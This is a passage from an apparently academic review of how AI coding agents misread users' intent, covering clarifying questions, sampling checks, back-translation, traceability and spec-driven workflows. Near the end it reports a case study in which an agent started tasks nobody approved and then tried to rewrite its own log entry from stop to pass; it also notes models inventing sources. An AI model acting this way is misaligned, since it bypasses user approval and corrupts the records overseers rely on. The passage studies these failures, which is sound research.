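These training results all come from simulated users. In *ClarEval* (2026), the user is a table of prepared replies. If an agent asks how to order a list, the reply is "Sort it descending." The simulated user in *LHAW* answers only questions about text the researchers removed, and tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything else. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, GPT-5 plays the user and can see the full issue.

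Such users make experiments repeatable, but they already have the missing information and answer without effort. The tennis secretary, by contrast, might need to consult the committee before deciding how far ahead members can book. A hurried answer could also be wrong. If the model asks "Do bookings last an hour?", the secretary might think of singles and say yes. L2 would be as wrong as before, but the secretary would appear to have confirmed it.

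Simulated users can also make questions look less useful than they are. If the researchers' full text didn't mention the school, a question about Tuesdays would count as unanswerable, even though a real secretary could answer it immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the full issue contains.

Some researchers have begun to involve real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which people worked with an agent on tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and then filled in a survey on whether the agent had asked too few or too many questions and how much time and effort the answers had taken. That effort is the q in the ask-or-guess rule, and most simulations leave q at zero.

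*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests how realistic a simulated user is. The researchers replayed recorded sessions with coding agents, replacing each person with a simulation of them. The analysis covers 16 people, who marked each simulated reply as "Sounds like me", "Partly" or "Not like me". They also rated whether the simulation asked for things and reacted to the agent as they would. But people can only guess how they would have reacted in a conversation they never had, and each replay ended after at most three simulated replies, too few to show whether someone would lose patience at the tenth question. A more direct test would ask people different numbers of questions about their own tasks, then compare the total time they spent on answers and rework.

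## Detecting drift by comparing readings and translating back

Clarifying questions cover only the gaps a model has detected, and agents often detect none. Two kinds of automatic check test for drift whether or not the model has flagged a problem. One samples several results from the same instruction and looks for differences between them. The other restates the finished specification in plain language and compares that with the original instruction. Neither interrupts the user unless it finds a discrepancy.

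### Sampling and grouping

Suppose a model writes the tennis booking page ten times from the secretary's sentence. Six of the pages confirm a booking immediately, and four send it to an administrator. The instruction allows both, and the split shows that the secretary needs to choose between them.

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built this idea into a system for short Python programs. One of their examples is the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. ClarifyGPT handles it in four stages:

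1. A language model writes some test inputs, here lists to sort. Ordinary software then makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item.
2. The model writes several programs for the request. ClarifyGPT runs them on the test inputs and groups those that return the same outputs. If there is only one group, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
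3. If there are several groups, the model compares one program from each, works out why they differ, and writes questions for the user. Here it asks whether the order should be ascending or descending.
4. ClarifyGPT adds the question and the answer to the request, and the model writes the final program.

The grouping depends on what the programs do, because two sorting programs can share almost no code and still return the same list every time.

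With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. A tool that questioned the user about every request reached 73.8%. However, the people answering could see each problem's tests, so unlike the tennis secretary, they could look up what the program was supposed to do. Some of the gain may come from details of the tests that reached the model through their answers. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the improvement was similar on a much larger set of tests (from 51.5% to 60.2%).

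### Agreement on the wrong reading

ClarifyGPT relies on the assumption that when a request has several readings, the programs a model writes for it will reflect more than one. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that the programs often reflect only one.

In one of their examples, the task is to return the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer. Given 3, 7.5 and the word "net", the programs would return 7.5 instead of 3. Since all the programs behave alike, a system like ClarifyGPT would put them in one group and ask no clarifying question.

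Richter and Papadakis call this *detrimental semantic collapse*, meaning that every sample behaves the same way and is wrong. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) had already reported a case in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for 20 programs to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which is ambiguous in the same way as Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list. Their request included an example in which every copy had to be deleted, but all 20 programs kept one.

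To see how common this is, Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per problem from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used three standard sets of programming problems, first with the ordinary wording and then with deliberately underspecified wording. The ranges below cover the models and, for MBPP, three ways of altering the wording.

| Problem set | All ten programs alike and wrong, ordinary wording | Rate with underspecified wording, as a multiple of the ordinary rate |
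|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 short problems) | just over 3% at the lowest | 1.07 to 3.67 |
| MBPP (378 beginners' problems) | 10% to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 |
| LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems) | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 |

A model can understand a problem and still write a wrong program. LiveCodeBench problems are hard, so a model can repeat the same faulty method ten times, which would explain why vaguer wording made no difference there. The problems also come with sample inputs and outputs, which replace some of the missing detail. On MBPP, which gives the clearest evidence about wording, the programs were alike and wrong for 23% to 55% of the underspecified problems.

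Underspecified wording still made samples differ more on average, by a factor of about 2.8 for Claude. So when samples differ, it can be worth asking what the instruction meant, but agreement between them is poor evidence that the instruction was clear.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, with a language model that knew the intended program playing the user. On MBPP problems with ambiguous wording, asking questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original wording. In 23% of the ambiguous problems, the samples agreed on a wrong program, so ClarifyGPT never asked a question.

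That share rose to 37.3% after one round of questions and to 48.7% by the end. Richter and Papadakis attribute part of the increase to questions about the wrong thing. If two faulty programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. The procedure also guarantees some increase, because a conversation ends only when all the samples agree, and any problem still unsolved then counts as agreement on a wrong program. The questions helped overall, but they also removed the disagreement that would have shown the user that mistakes remained.

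### How many samples to draw

Suppose a model departs from its usual reading in a fraction ε of its samples. If the samples are independent, the chance that k of them all show the usual reading is (1 − ε)^k. To keep that chance at or below some limit δ, we need:

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the division gives 58.4, so k is 59. A model that gave a different reading at least 5% of the time would produce 59 matching samples less than 5% of the time. So if all 59 samples match, other readings are probably rare in that model's output.

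The formula doesn't guarantee that the usual reading is the right one. A model that always returns the largest number would pass with 59 samples or 59 million. It also doesn't cover differences that the test inputs don't expose. Two booking pages with different rules for Saturdays will look identical if every test booking is for a Monday.

By the same 95% standard, ten samples rule out only alternative readings that make up about 26% of the output or more. Ruling out those that make up 1% or more (ε = 0.01) takes 299 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing 300 for every MBPP problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $13 for ten. A cheaper option is to raise the model's temperature, which makes its output more varied. When GPT-4.1-mini's temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of MBPP problems on which its samples were all alike and wrong fell from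 15.1% to 10.3%.

### Disagreement when the wording is clear

Samples can also differ because some of the programs have bugs. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote clear programming tasks to make them ambiguous, then compared the programs that models wrote for each version. On one set of 164 tasks, pairs of programs from a pool of five models had different test results 57.3% of the time when the wording was ambiguous and 51.0% when it was clear. When both programs came from GPT-4, the figures were 31.4% and 22.8%. A system that asked the user to clarify whenever programs differed would have asked many needless questions, though these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones write fewer bugs.

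Asking a model directly whether a text is ambiguous worked no better. In one test by Yang, Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 recognised 97% of the texts with an ambiguous word, but only about half the texts it called ambiguous really were. This implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear texts.

Some systems resolve the disagreement automatically. SpecFix, a tool by Jia and colleagues, rewrites a request so that the programs a model writes from it agree with each other and with any examples in the text. It changed about 24% of the requests in two benchmarks and raised the overall share of problems solved on the first attempt by 4.3 percentage points. This works if the request contains a helpful example or if the model's most common reading is right. Otherwise, it makes a wrong reading look settled.

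*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a similar process for 64 requirements for hemodialysis, which filters a patient's blood by machine. A model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and for 12 of the 64, the translations differed in meaning. After automated clarification, the translations of each requirement agreed. This agreement shows consistency, but a clinician would still have to confirm that the chosen meanings were right.

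### Building two readings on purpose

A model can name an open question and write a program for each answer, instead of waiting for samples to differ. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) uses the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The model lists what the request leaves open, including what to do with a negative radius. It then writes two throwaway programs that should differ only on that point and proposes an input to tell them apart. A computer runs both programs and keeps the input only if the results differ. It would keep a radius of −2, because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51, but not a radius of 3.5, because both return the same volume. The person then sees the input with its two results and picks the result they want.

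Mitsui tested this on 40 tasks, each with one planted open question. When the models only listed open questions and suggested inputs, Claude Sonnet 5 found an input that separated the two planted readings in 31 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 36. Writing and running the paired programs raised both totals to 37. After Mitsui removed inputs that were unusable or that exposed some other difference, the totals were 34 and 36, respectively.

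Tests written by a model were a weaker safeguard. Mitsui had three models generate 600 sets of tests from the same requests, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that could distinguish between the two readings.

The approach avoids collapse because the model has to write both versions, even the one it would normally never choose. But it still depends on the model identifying the question. The planted questions were about common programming conventions, which a model is likely to identify, and a language model drafted the tasks. The lists can also be long. When Mitsui had a model list the open points in some of the requests, it always included the planted one, but the typical list had seven entries, and a person would have to deal with the others too.

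### Translating the specification back

Sampling examines the instruction, but even a clear instruction can lead to a faulty specification. *Back-translation* checks the specification by having a model restate it in plain language without seeing the instruction.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies this to formal specifications. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element from a list and return the rest, but the formal specification requires the result to contain everything except the last element. A verifier would therefore approve a program that removes the last element instead of the first.

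Claimcheck uses two models. The first reads the formal specification and writes that the result contains "all elements except the last one". The second, the judge, compares this sentence with the requirement without seeing the formal specification. It reports that the requirement calls for removing the first element, while the restatement describes removing the last.

The model that writes the restatement must not have access to the requirement, because the restatement might then reflect the requirement rather than the specification. When Amster and colleagues gave the model the requirement, claimcheck's detection rate for faulty specifications fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

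Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text in one of four languages. Dafny is for programs, while Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are for both programs and mathematical statements. In 1,380 pairs, the two texts don't match, usually because the researchers or the makers of an earlier benchmark altered one of them. The other 1,854 match, including 1,029 in which the researchers reworded the formal text without changing its meaning. A judge therefore can't score well just by detecting that somebody has edited the text.

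Amster and colleagues compared claimcheck with a single model given both texts and the same guidance on harmless rewordings and common errors. The table shows results for two of the languages. The false-alarm rates for Lean are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Mismatches caught | Matching pairs wrongly disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 92.3% | 14% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 94.5% | 8% |
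| Lean, single model | 95.9% | about 30% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 88.4% | about 13% |

Most of the benefit comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck missed about 77 of the 665 mismatches, compared with 27 for the single model. If a missed error would do serious harm and a false alarm takes a minute of reading, the single model is the better choice for Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck both missed fewer mismatches and raised fewer false alarms.

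The benefit also depends on the judge. In a variant where the judge saw the formal text as well as the restatement, weaker judges improved a great deal, but Gemini 3.7 Flash scored within a point of its score from a single call with the same guidance. Back-translation may therefore matter less as models improve. Earlier evidence is also mixed. Amster and colleagues cite a comparison on model-written statements where a judge that saw both texts directly did better than one that used a back-translation.

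The mismatches in the benchmark are also simpler than many real ones. In the Isabelle and Rocq pairs, most are statements turned into their opposites, which are easy to notice. All the texts are short, and each requirement is supposed to mean the same as its formal version. When a model expands one sentence into a specification, the result always contains more than the instruction, so the judge would also have to decide which additions are reasonable.

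### Writing the specification in two formal languages

If a model tends to make the same mistake, voting among its specifications doesn't help. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of the function that finds the last number smaller than the one before it. Eight had the fault that let a program return −1 for any list, and only five were right. No other meaning was more common, so the faulty one would have won the vote.

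Their remedy is to make the model express the same task in two ways. Software cuts ten trial specifications, written in ordinary formal logic, into pieces that become the vocabulary of two small languages. It chooses the cuts so that each trial specification has a different structure in each language. For the rule "if the court is free, confirm the booking", one language might have a single term for "if the court is free, then", while the other has separate terms for "if … then" and "the court is free".

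The model writes ten specifications in each language. A *solver*, a program that can prove whether two formulas are equivalent, then looks for a specification in one language that means the same as one in the other. The method accepts only specifications that have a match. The model can't repeat a familiar formula in both languages, so it should be less likely to make the same mistake twice.

Dai and colleagues compared this with voting and with a round-trip check. The check translates a specification into English and back into logic, and keeps the specification if its meaning hasn't changed. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every right answer they tested and rejected every faulty program in their collection. The percentages are averages over three model settings.

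| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 52% | 73% | 43% | 49% |
| Round trip | 49% | 65% | 28% | 52% |
| Two languages | 60% | 30% | 57% | 9% |

Specifications that passed the two-language check were more likely to be correct, but about four in ten were still wrong. The method accepted no specification for most tasks. This was partly justified, since only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had any correct specification among the initial samples.

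The round trip did worst on both sets. Unlike claimcheck, it doesn't compare the English version with the original request, so a wrong specification passes if both translations are accurate.

Using two languages reduced shared mistakes but did not eliminate them. When two wrong specifications were written in the same ordinary logic, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. When they were written in the two languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%. The same model writes in both languages, and both vocabularies come from the same trial specifications, so an early misreading can end up in both.

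Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a real ambiguity. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the instructions don't specify the answer when the word to search for is empty. In ordinary logic, 13 of 22 valid specifications gave the answer "yes" and two gave "no". In one of the new languages, eight of ten gave "no", while in the other all ten gave "yes". The question would have seemed settled in any one language, but comparing them showed that only the user could decide it.

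### When the writer and the checker share a mistake

An automatic check is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the specification. Suppose 10% of a specification's lines are wrong and a checker catches 90% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss an error whatever caused it, 1% of the lines are wrong and unnoticed. But if half of the errors come from a misreading that the checker shares, it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so 5.5% of the lines are wrong and unnoticed.

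Suppose the tennis club means all adults when it asks to let "seniors" book first, but the specification gives priority to members aged 60 and over. A model could translate that line back accurately, and a judge that also takes "seniors" to mean older people would find that the restatement matches the instruction. Hiding the instruction from the model that writes the restatement doesn't prevent this, because the judge still has to interpret the instruction.

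Using a different model as the judge may help, but Dai and colleagues cite research showing that different models also make correlated errors. Models that learned from similar text are likely to have similar defaults.

Comparison can also miss errors that the requirement and the formal specification share. Amster and colleagues left out 60 of an earlier benchmark's pairs, in which somebody had weakened both texts. In many of these pairs the two texts still agreed, so claimcheck would have found no mismatch even though both were wrong.

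### The tennis specification

Sampling could expose L2, L3 and L4. Real booking systems vary in how long a booking lasts, whether anyone has to approve it and whether members pay, so versions of the page might well differ on these points. But if every version has one-hour bookings, comparing them won't reveal L2.

Back-translation is most useful at a later stage, such as after the secretary has corrected the four lines and a model has turned them into formal logic. If the formal version limits doubles matches to one hour, a plain restatement of it will conflict with the corrected text, and a judge should notice. Comparing the original L1 to L4 with the secretary's one-sentence instruction is harder, because the instruction doesn't mention logging in or card payments, and a strict judge would object to both of the lines that add them while a lenient judge would accept both.

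None of these checks can establish that the club's court is closed to members on Tuesdays. The secretary of a second tennis club, whose court is free all week, could type exactly the same sentence. The model would receive the same text from both clubs, so it would have the same chance of producing any given specification for each. A checker that reads only the instruction and the specification can't tell the clubs apart. If it approves a page that takes Tuesday bookings, it is right about one club and wrong about the other. Using more samples, models or formal languages doesn't change this, because none of them adds information about the school.

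The checks could still prompt someone to ask the secretary about closing times. One of the ten sampled pages might happen to show the court as closed for maintenance on Mondays, or a model that lists open points, as Mitsui proposes, might include the court's opening days.

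## Tracing each requirement to its source

A specification is longer than its instruction, so comparing the two shows a difference on almost every line. *Traceability* helps a reviewer sort these differences. It is the ability to follow a requirement backward to the people and statements it came from, and forward to the design, code and tests that depend on it. A reviewer tracing L4 of the tennis specification would look backward for someone who wanted members to pay by card, and forward for the payment form, the code behind it and the test that tries to book without a card.

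### Why origins get lost

For *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) spent a year studying why software teams still struggled with traceability when so many tools claimed to support it. They reviewed more than 100 tools and gathered the views of more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires and interviews. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability were in tracing requirements back to their origins, though the paper gives no figure for "most".

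The most common complaint was that people could not find or reach the sources of a requirement. Sometimes company politics kept developers away from them, and sometimes nobody had kept track of who was involved. Small teams had less trouble because everyone knew who was responsible for what. Practitioners agreed that it was most useful to know where a requirement had ultimately come from and who had worked on it. When the documents didn't answer a question, they talked to those people. Gotel and Finkelstein therefore doubted that better records alone would solve the problem.

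They also found that recording where requirements come from is extra work for the people who do it, while much of the benefit goes to others. A model removes most of that work because it can write a source next to every line in seconds. But if a requirement comes from a learned default, no person asked for it. If the secretary asks why members must pay by card, the model can give a reason, but it may have just made that reason up.

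The forward part has better experimental support. In *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, Mäder and Egyed (2011) had 52 people carry out real maintenance tasks on two software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, people worked 21% faster on average and produced 60% more correct solutions. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* describes an experiment of the same design with 71 people, who sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. They were 24% faster with links and produced 50% more correct solutions.

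The two experiments have such similar designs that they may share participants, so they are weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be. They also tested whether links help people change a program. If the secretary corrects L2 to allow two-hour bookings, forward links would show a developer which form, code and tests to change, but not who had wanted one-hour bookings.

### Source labels on the tennis specification

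A model can record the backward link by labelling each line as it writes it:

- *Stated*: the person's own words contain the requirement.
- *Inferred*: the requirement follows from a source that the label names, such as a phrase in the instruction or a page of the club's rules.
- *Assumed*: no source settles the question, so the model chose an answer.

The first row below is not one of the model's four lines, but shows what a stated requirement would look like.

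| Requirement | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Members can book the court on a web page | stated | the instruction |
| L1: members log in | inferred | "our members" |
| L2: a booking lasts exactly one hour | assumed | none |
| L3: an administrator approves requests | assumed | none |
| L4: members pay by card | assumed | none |

With the labels, the secretary can see that card payment has no source and can strike it out. In a specification of 200 lines, the secretary could also use the labels to decide where to start reading.

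A line without a source can still be right. "The page emails a confirmation" would be an assumption too, but the secretary would probably welcome it. Sources also need checking. If the club's rules included the sentence "A singles match lasts one hour", a model could label L2 as inferred and quote the rule accurately, but L2 could still be wrong because the rule doesn't cover doubles.

The labels can't reveal the missing Tuesday rule, because the specification has no line for it. A reviewer can catch some omissions by going through the sources and checking that a line in the specification covers each statement. If the secretary had attached an email about the school, this check would show that the specification had left it out. The table shows what each combination looks like.

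| | In the specification | Not in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| In a source | L1, members log in | A condition from the email that the model dropped |
| Not in any source | L4, card payment | The school's Tuesdays |

Tracing each requirement in the specification back to the sources reveals additions, such as the card payment, and tracing the sources forward to the specification reveals omissions, such as the dropped condition. Neither check will reveal the school's Tuesdays if nobody has written them down.

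### Asking a model for its sources

*REQINONE* (Zhu, Cordeiro and Sun, 2025) describes a system that turns notes and meeting transcripts into a requirements document. One prompt summarises the text, another extracts the requirements, and a third sorts them into categories. The extraction prompt has a "Trace to Source" section, which requires the model to give the source of each requirement and the reason for extracting it. The researchers expected that having to justify each requirement would stop the model from inventing any.

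In a blind comparison, three software engineering experts rated documents the system produced using three different models, one GPT-4 wrote from a single prompt, and one an entry-level engineer wrote. The single-prompt GPT-4 document contained more requirements with no basis in the source text than the system's documents from GPT-4o and Llama 3. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tracing instruction.

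The tracing instruction may well have helped, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The system also used different models, split the work into steps and imposed a sentence pattern, and the researchers did not run it without the instruction. The experts rated only five requirements from each document. A document can also label its sources clearly and still contain poor requirements. The version that used a small DeepSeek-R1 model scored best for traceability but worst for the quality of its requirements.

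A model can also invent a plausible source. In the simplest case, it makes up a quotation, which software can catch by searching the original text for the exact words. A real quotation that doesn't support the requirement is harder to catch. In Rahmanian and colleagues' class diagram exercises, DeepSeek-R1 misused real phrases this way, and many of the documents that Wen and colleagues' research agents cited didn't support the claims attached to them.

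Invented sources are harmful because readers pay less attention to lines that seem to have a source. Suppose a specification contains ten assumptions, four of them wrong, and the secretary reads only the lines labelled "assumed". If the labels are accurate, the secretary sees all four errors. If the model attaches an invented source to three of the ten at random, the secretary misses 1.2 errors on average. In practice the secretary could miss more, since a model that misreads a phrase will tend to cite that phrase as the source of the resulting error.

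Models can be just as wrong when they report that a source is missing. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, GPT-5.4 mini wrote requirements from existing programs and named the files and functions that implemented them. It was nearly always right when it described a requirement as implemented. The researchers also asked it for some requirements that the program did not appear to implement. A human evaluator judged that the program did implement 73.8% of those without wording defects.

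One likely reason is that the model saw only a few parts of the code each time, so it had little basis for concluding that something was missing from the rest. A model labelling the tennis specification could make the same mistake if it had read the instruction but not the club's rules. Both results are about whether the program does what the requirement describes. They don't measure whether the model pointed to the right lines of code, so the accuracy of the links is still uncertain.

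### Tracing an agent's actions

Analysts in databases and security often use *provenance analysis* to work out where a piece of data came from and how it was produced. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, apply it to *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to act on other software. Before an agent sends a payment or edits a file, their system looks for support for the action in the user's request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier actions. The rereading method in *MASDRIFT* instead turned the request into rules before the work began.

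The system makes three checks. The first is whether the tool suits the task. If a user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails this check. The second is whether the details have a source:

for every detail with value v, some piece of evidence e exists from which v follows

A payment of $300 fails because the request contains only $30. The exact value doesn't have to appear in the evidence, so $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The last check is whether the evidence supports only one action. If the user says to "handle" a payment request, paying and declining are both possible, so the system stops the agent and the user can be asked. For this check, the model lists the possible actions without seeing which one the agent chose, which makes it less likely to rationalise that choice.

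She and her colleagues compared this with asking a model directly whether an action matched the user's request, and with a single prompt that covered all three checks. They used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. The Agent-SafetyBench requests lacked information the agent needed, while WorkBench contained a broader mix of office tasks. The figures are averages over 11 models.

| | Direct question | Single prompt about sources | Three separate checks |
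|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: bad runs missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| WorkBench: bad runs missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: good runs interrupted | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: successful runs interrupted | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Asking about sources accounted for most of the improvement on Agent-SafetyBench, even in a single prompt. The benefit was less consistent on WorkBench, where GPT-5 missed 2.3% of bad runs with the direct question and 7.4% with the separate checks. The rise in interruptions on Agent-SafetyBench was not statistically significant, but with only 34 good runs the test could easily have missed a real increase.

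The method would need changes before it could check a specification. It skips free text, such as the body of an email, because people expect an agent to compose that itself. A specification contains values that need a source, such as a booking length of 60 minutes, but much of it is prose that the method would skip. The rule that only one action may fit the evidence would also flag nearly every design decision, including the length of a booking and the colour of a button. Finally, the system takes the agent's own plan as given. If the plan includes "set up card payments", a tool call that does this matches the plan, though nobody at the club asked for card payments.

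### Specification-first coding in practice

Developers who have agents write a specification before the code could keep these links as they go. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied what these developers do. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for this way of working, and read discussions on Reddit. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories, nearly all first added in 2025 or later. To avoid homework and abandoned experiments, they based their repository findings on 266 active, popular projects. Two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, produced 89% of the files in that sample.

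Practitioners agreed that a specification should capture intent, but most tool users also include instructions for building the software. From a sample of 1,000 documents that Gemini 2.5 Pro classified, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain such instructions. Three quarters of those specifications name things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions.

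Some of this detail is useful, because an agent can't guess a company's internal rules. But the lines come from different kinds of sources. "Members can book for two hours" comes from the club, while "Store bookings in the CourtManager class" comes from a developer or an agent. If someone reorganises the code, the second line becomes false even though nobody's wishes have changed.

Practitioners also reported that specifications go out of date. In one of the paper's examples, the specified session limit is 30 minutes, but the program allows 60. Either the agent departed from the specification, or someone later decided on 60 and didn't update the text. A developer can find the mismatch with an automatic comparison, but can't use it to determine which number is right. If a note recorded that the 30 minutes came from the security team, the developer would at least know whom to ask.

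It is unclear how common this decay is. In the sample, 81.5% of specification files have only one recorded change, but that may not indicate neglect. OpenSpec moves each completed change to an archive, and a file's recorded history doesn't carry over when it moves. Many archived files are also records of past work that nobody needs to update.

Participants said they compared code with its specification mainly when they finished a change, so a later change could make the two differ without anyone noticing. Those who wanted continuous checks built their own, which were costly, and unreliable when agents ran them. One tool's checking command worked about half the time. Most tool users read specifications only in part or left the review to other agents, which may share the misreadings of the agent that wrote them.

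Even a complete history may not preserve the source of a decision. In most archived records, agents described what had changed but not why. When developers work only in chat, the reasons are lost with the session.

### When the agent keeps the record

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a process with much stricter record-keeping. Claude Code wrote a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user had to approve each before the next stage began. A separate reviewer agent checked each document against a list of defects. The specification also had to include a table confirming every technical claim against a source the agent had opened.

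The agent didn't always supply the evidence the rule required. In the four projects with surviving reviewer reports, the first review of every specification found at least one defect serious enough to block approval. Across all reviews of specifications, the most common blocking defect was a technical claim with no entry in the table. Nobody independently checked how many of these findings were correct.

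An agent can attribute a decision to someone who never made it. In one incident, the main agent was revising a book and asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The researchers, who were also the users, replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list.

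The reviewer pointed out that nobody had approved these tasks. The main agent edited them and started the work within two minutes, without asking the users. The users later ordered it to undo the replacement. Checking the source had revealed the missing approval, but the agent that received the warning also decided whether to stop.

The same agent kept the log. After the reversal, it recorded that the round of work had to stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived. A source record is more trustworthy if it quotes the person's exact words and the agent can't edit it afterwards.

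These examples show what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Abdo and Brom designed the process, ran all nine pieces of work themselves and did not compare them with work done without the controls.

### Better specifications and fewer bug fixes

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, looked for evidence that good specifications bring benefits. They scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, such as whether each requirement has one clear meaning and can be checked. The 40 practices they derived from the best examples include giving every requirement a permanent number, linking requirements to the work that implements them, and marking open decisions as needing clarification.

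Bug fixes made up a median of 11.8% of *commits* (recorded changes to the code) in projects with scores in the top third, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. This is a correlation, and several things other than the specifications could explain it.

Projects in the top group had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom group. A larger team may have more people to write specifications and to catch bugs before they enter the code. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge that having more contributors may lead to better specifications, rather than the other way round.

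The measure also depends on how a team works. The researchers counted commits whose messages began with a phrase such as "fix:" or "hotfix", so a team that wrote "Correct the date check" would appear to fix fewer bugs. The share of fixes also falls if a project makes more commits of other kinds. The median number of commits was 942 in the top group and 439 in the bottom group. A project with the top group's median number of commits and median share of fixes would have about 111 bug fixes, and one with the bottom group's medians would have about 90. Real projects don't match both medians exactly, but a lower percentage of fixes doesn't have to mean fewer bugs.

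A more direct measure, an automatic analysis of the code, found a median of 0.235 bugs per thousand lines in the top group and 0.248 in the bottom group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all the projects, higher scores went with slightly fewer bugs per line, but the relationship was weak.

The total score combines ten qualities, so even a proven benefit would not show that traceability was responsible. Most of the 15 practitioners interviewed endorsed linking requirements to their implementation, but four disagreed. One of the four predicted that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". Another participant had an agent check for requirements that the code did not yet implement, which uses the links without anyone having to read them all.

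Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. Agents would get the same tasks under three conditions: the developer writes a specification and the agent receives it, the developer writes one but the agent doesn't receive it, or nobody writes one. If the first two conditions produced equally good software, the benefit would come from the developer having thought the task through.

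## Checking the specification with the person who asked

With source labels, the secretary can see that nobody asked for card payments and decide whether the club wants them anyway. But a user who can't read code can't check a program directly, as Councilman and colleagues point out, so validation needs something the user can judge without reading it.

The person who asked can check the specification by reading it, judging examples of what it allows and forbids, or trying a prototype. The table shows what each method would reveal about L2, the one-hour limit.

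| Form of check | What the secretary sees | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "A booking lasts exactly one hour" | Conditions that have no line |
| Example | The page refuses a member who wants 2:00 to 4:00 | Cases that nobody made into an example |
| Prototype | A booking form with no way to choose two hours | Screens and dates the secretary doesn't try |

Reading the specification covers every line, but the reader has to work out what each one would mean in practice. A secretary who is thinking of singles will see nothing wrong with L2. An example clearly shows the consequence of a line, but only for one case. With a prototype, the secretary may find a problem that nobody thought to write an example for.

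Councilman and colleagues tried to help users check specifications more reliably by reading them. For Ansible, a language for configuring computers, they designed a formal notation that resembles ordinary English. The user confirms a statement in this notation, and software then checks generated programs against it. On 21 tasks, the checker verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%.

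These figures measure what happens after the user confirms the statement. The researchers also expect the statement to permit more than the user wants, because it will probably omit whatever the user left out of the description. The secretary could confirm every word of the statement and still get a page that takes Tuesday bookings.

### Ratings from the people with the idea

In two studies, people rated requirements written to express their own wishes. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, collected 50 people's descriptions of software they wanted built. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of requirements from a single prompt, and a freelancer did the same in an hour. Freelancers who had questions were told only to use their best guess. The people who wanted the software then scored how well each document matched what they had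 in mind, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written which.

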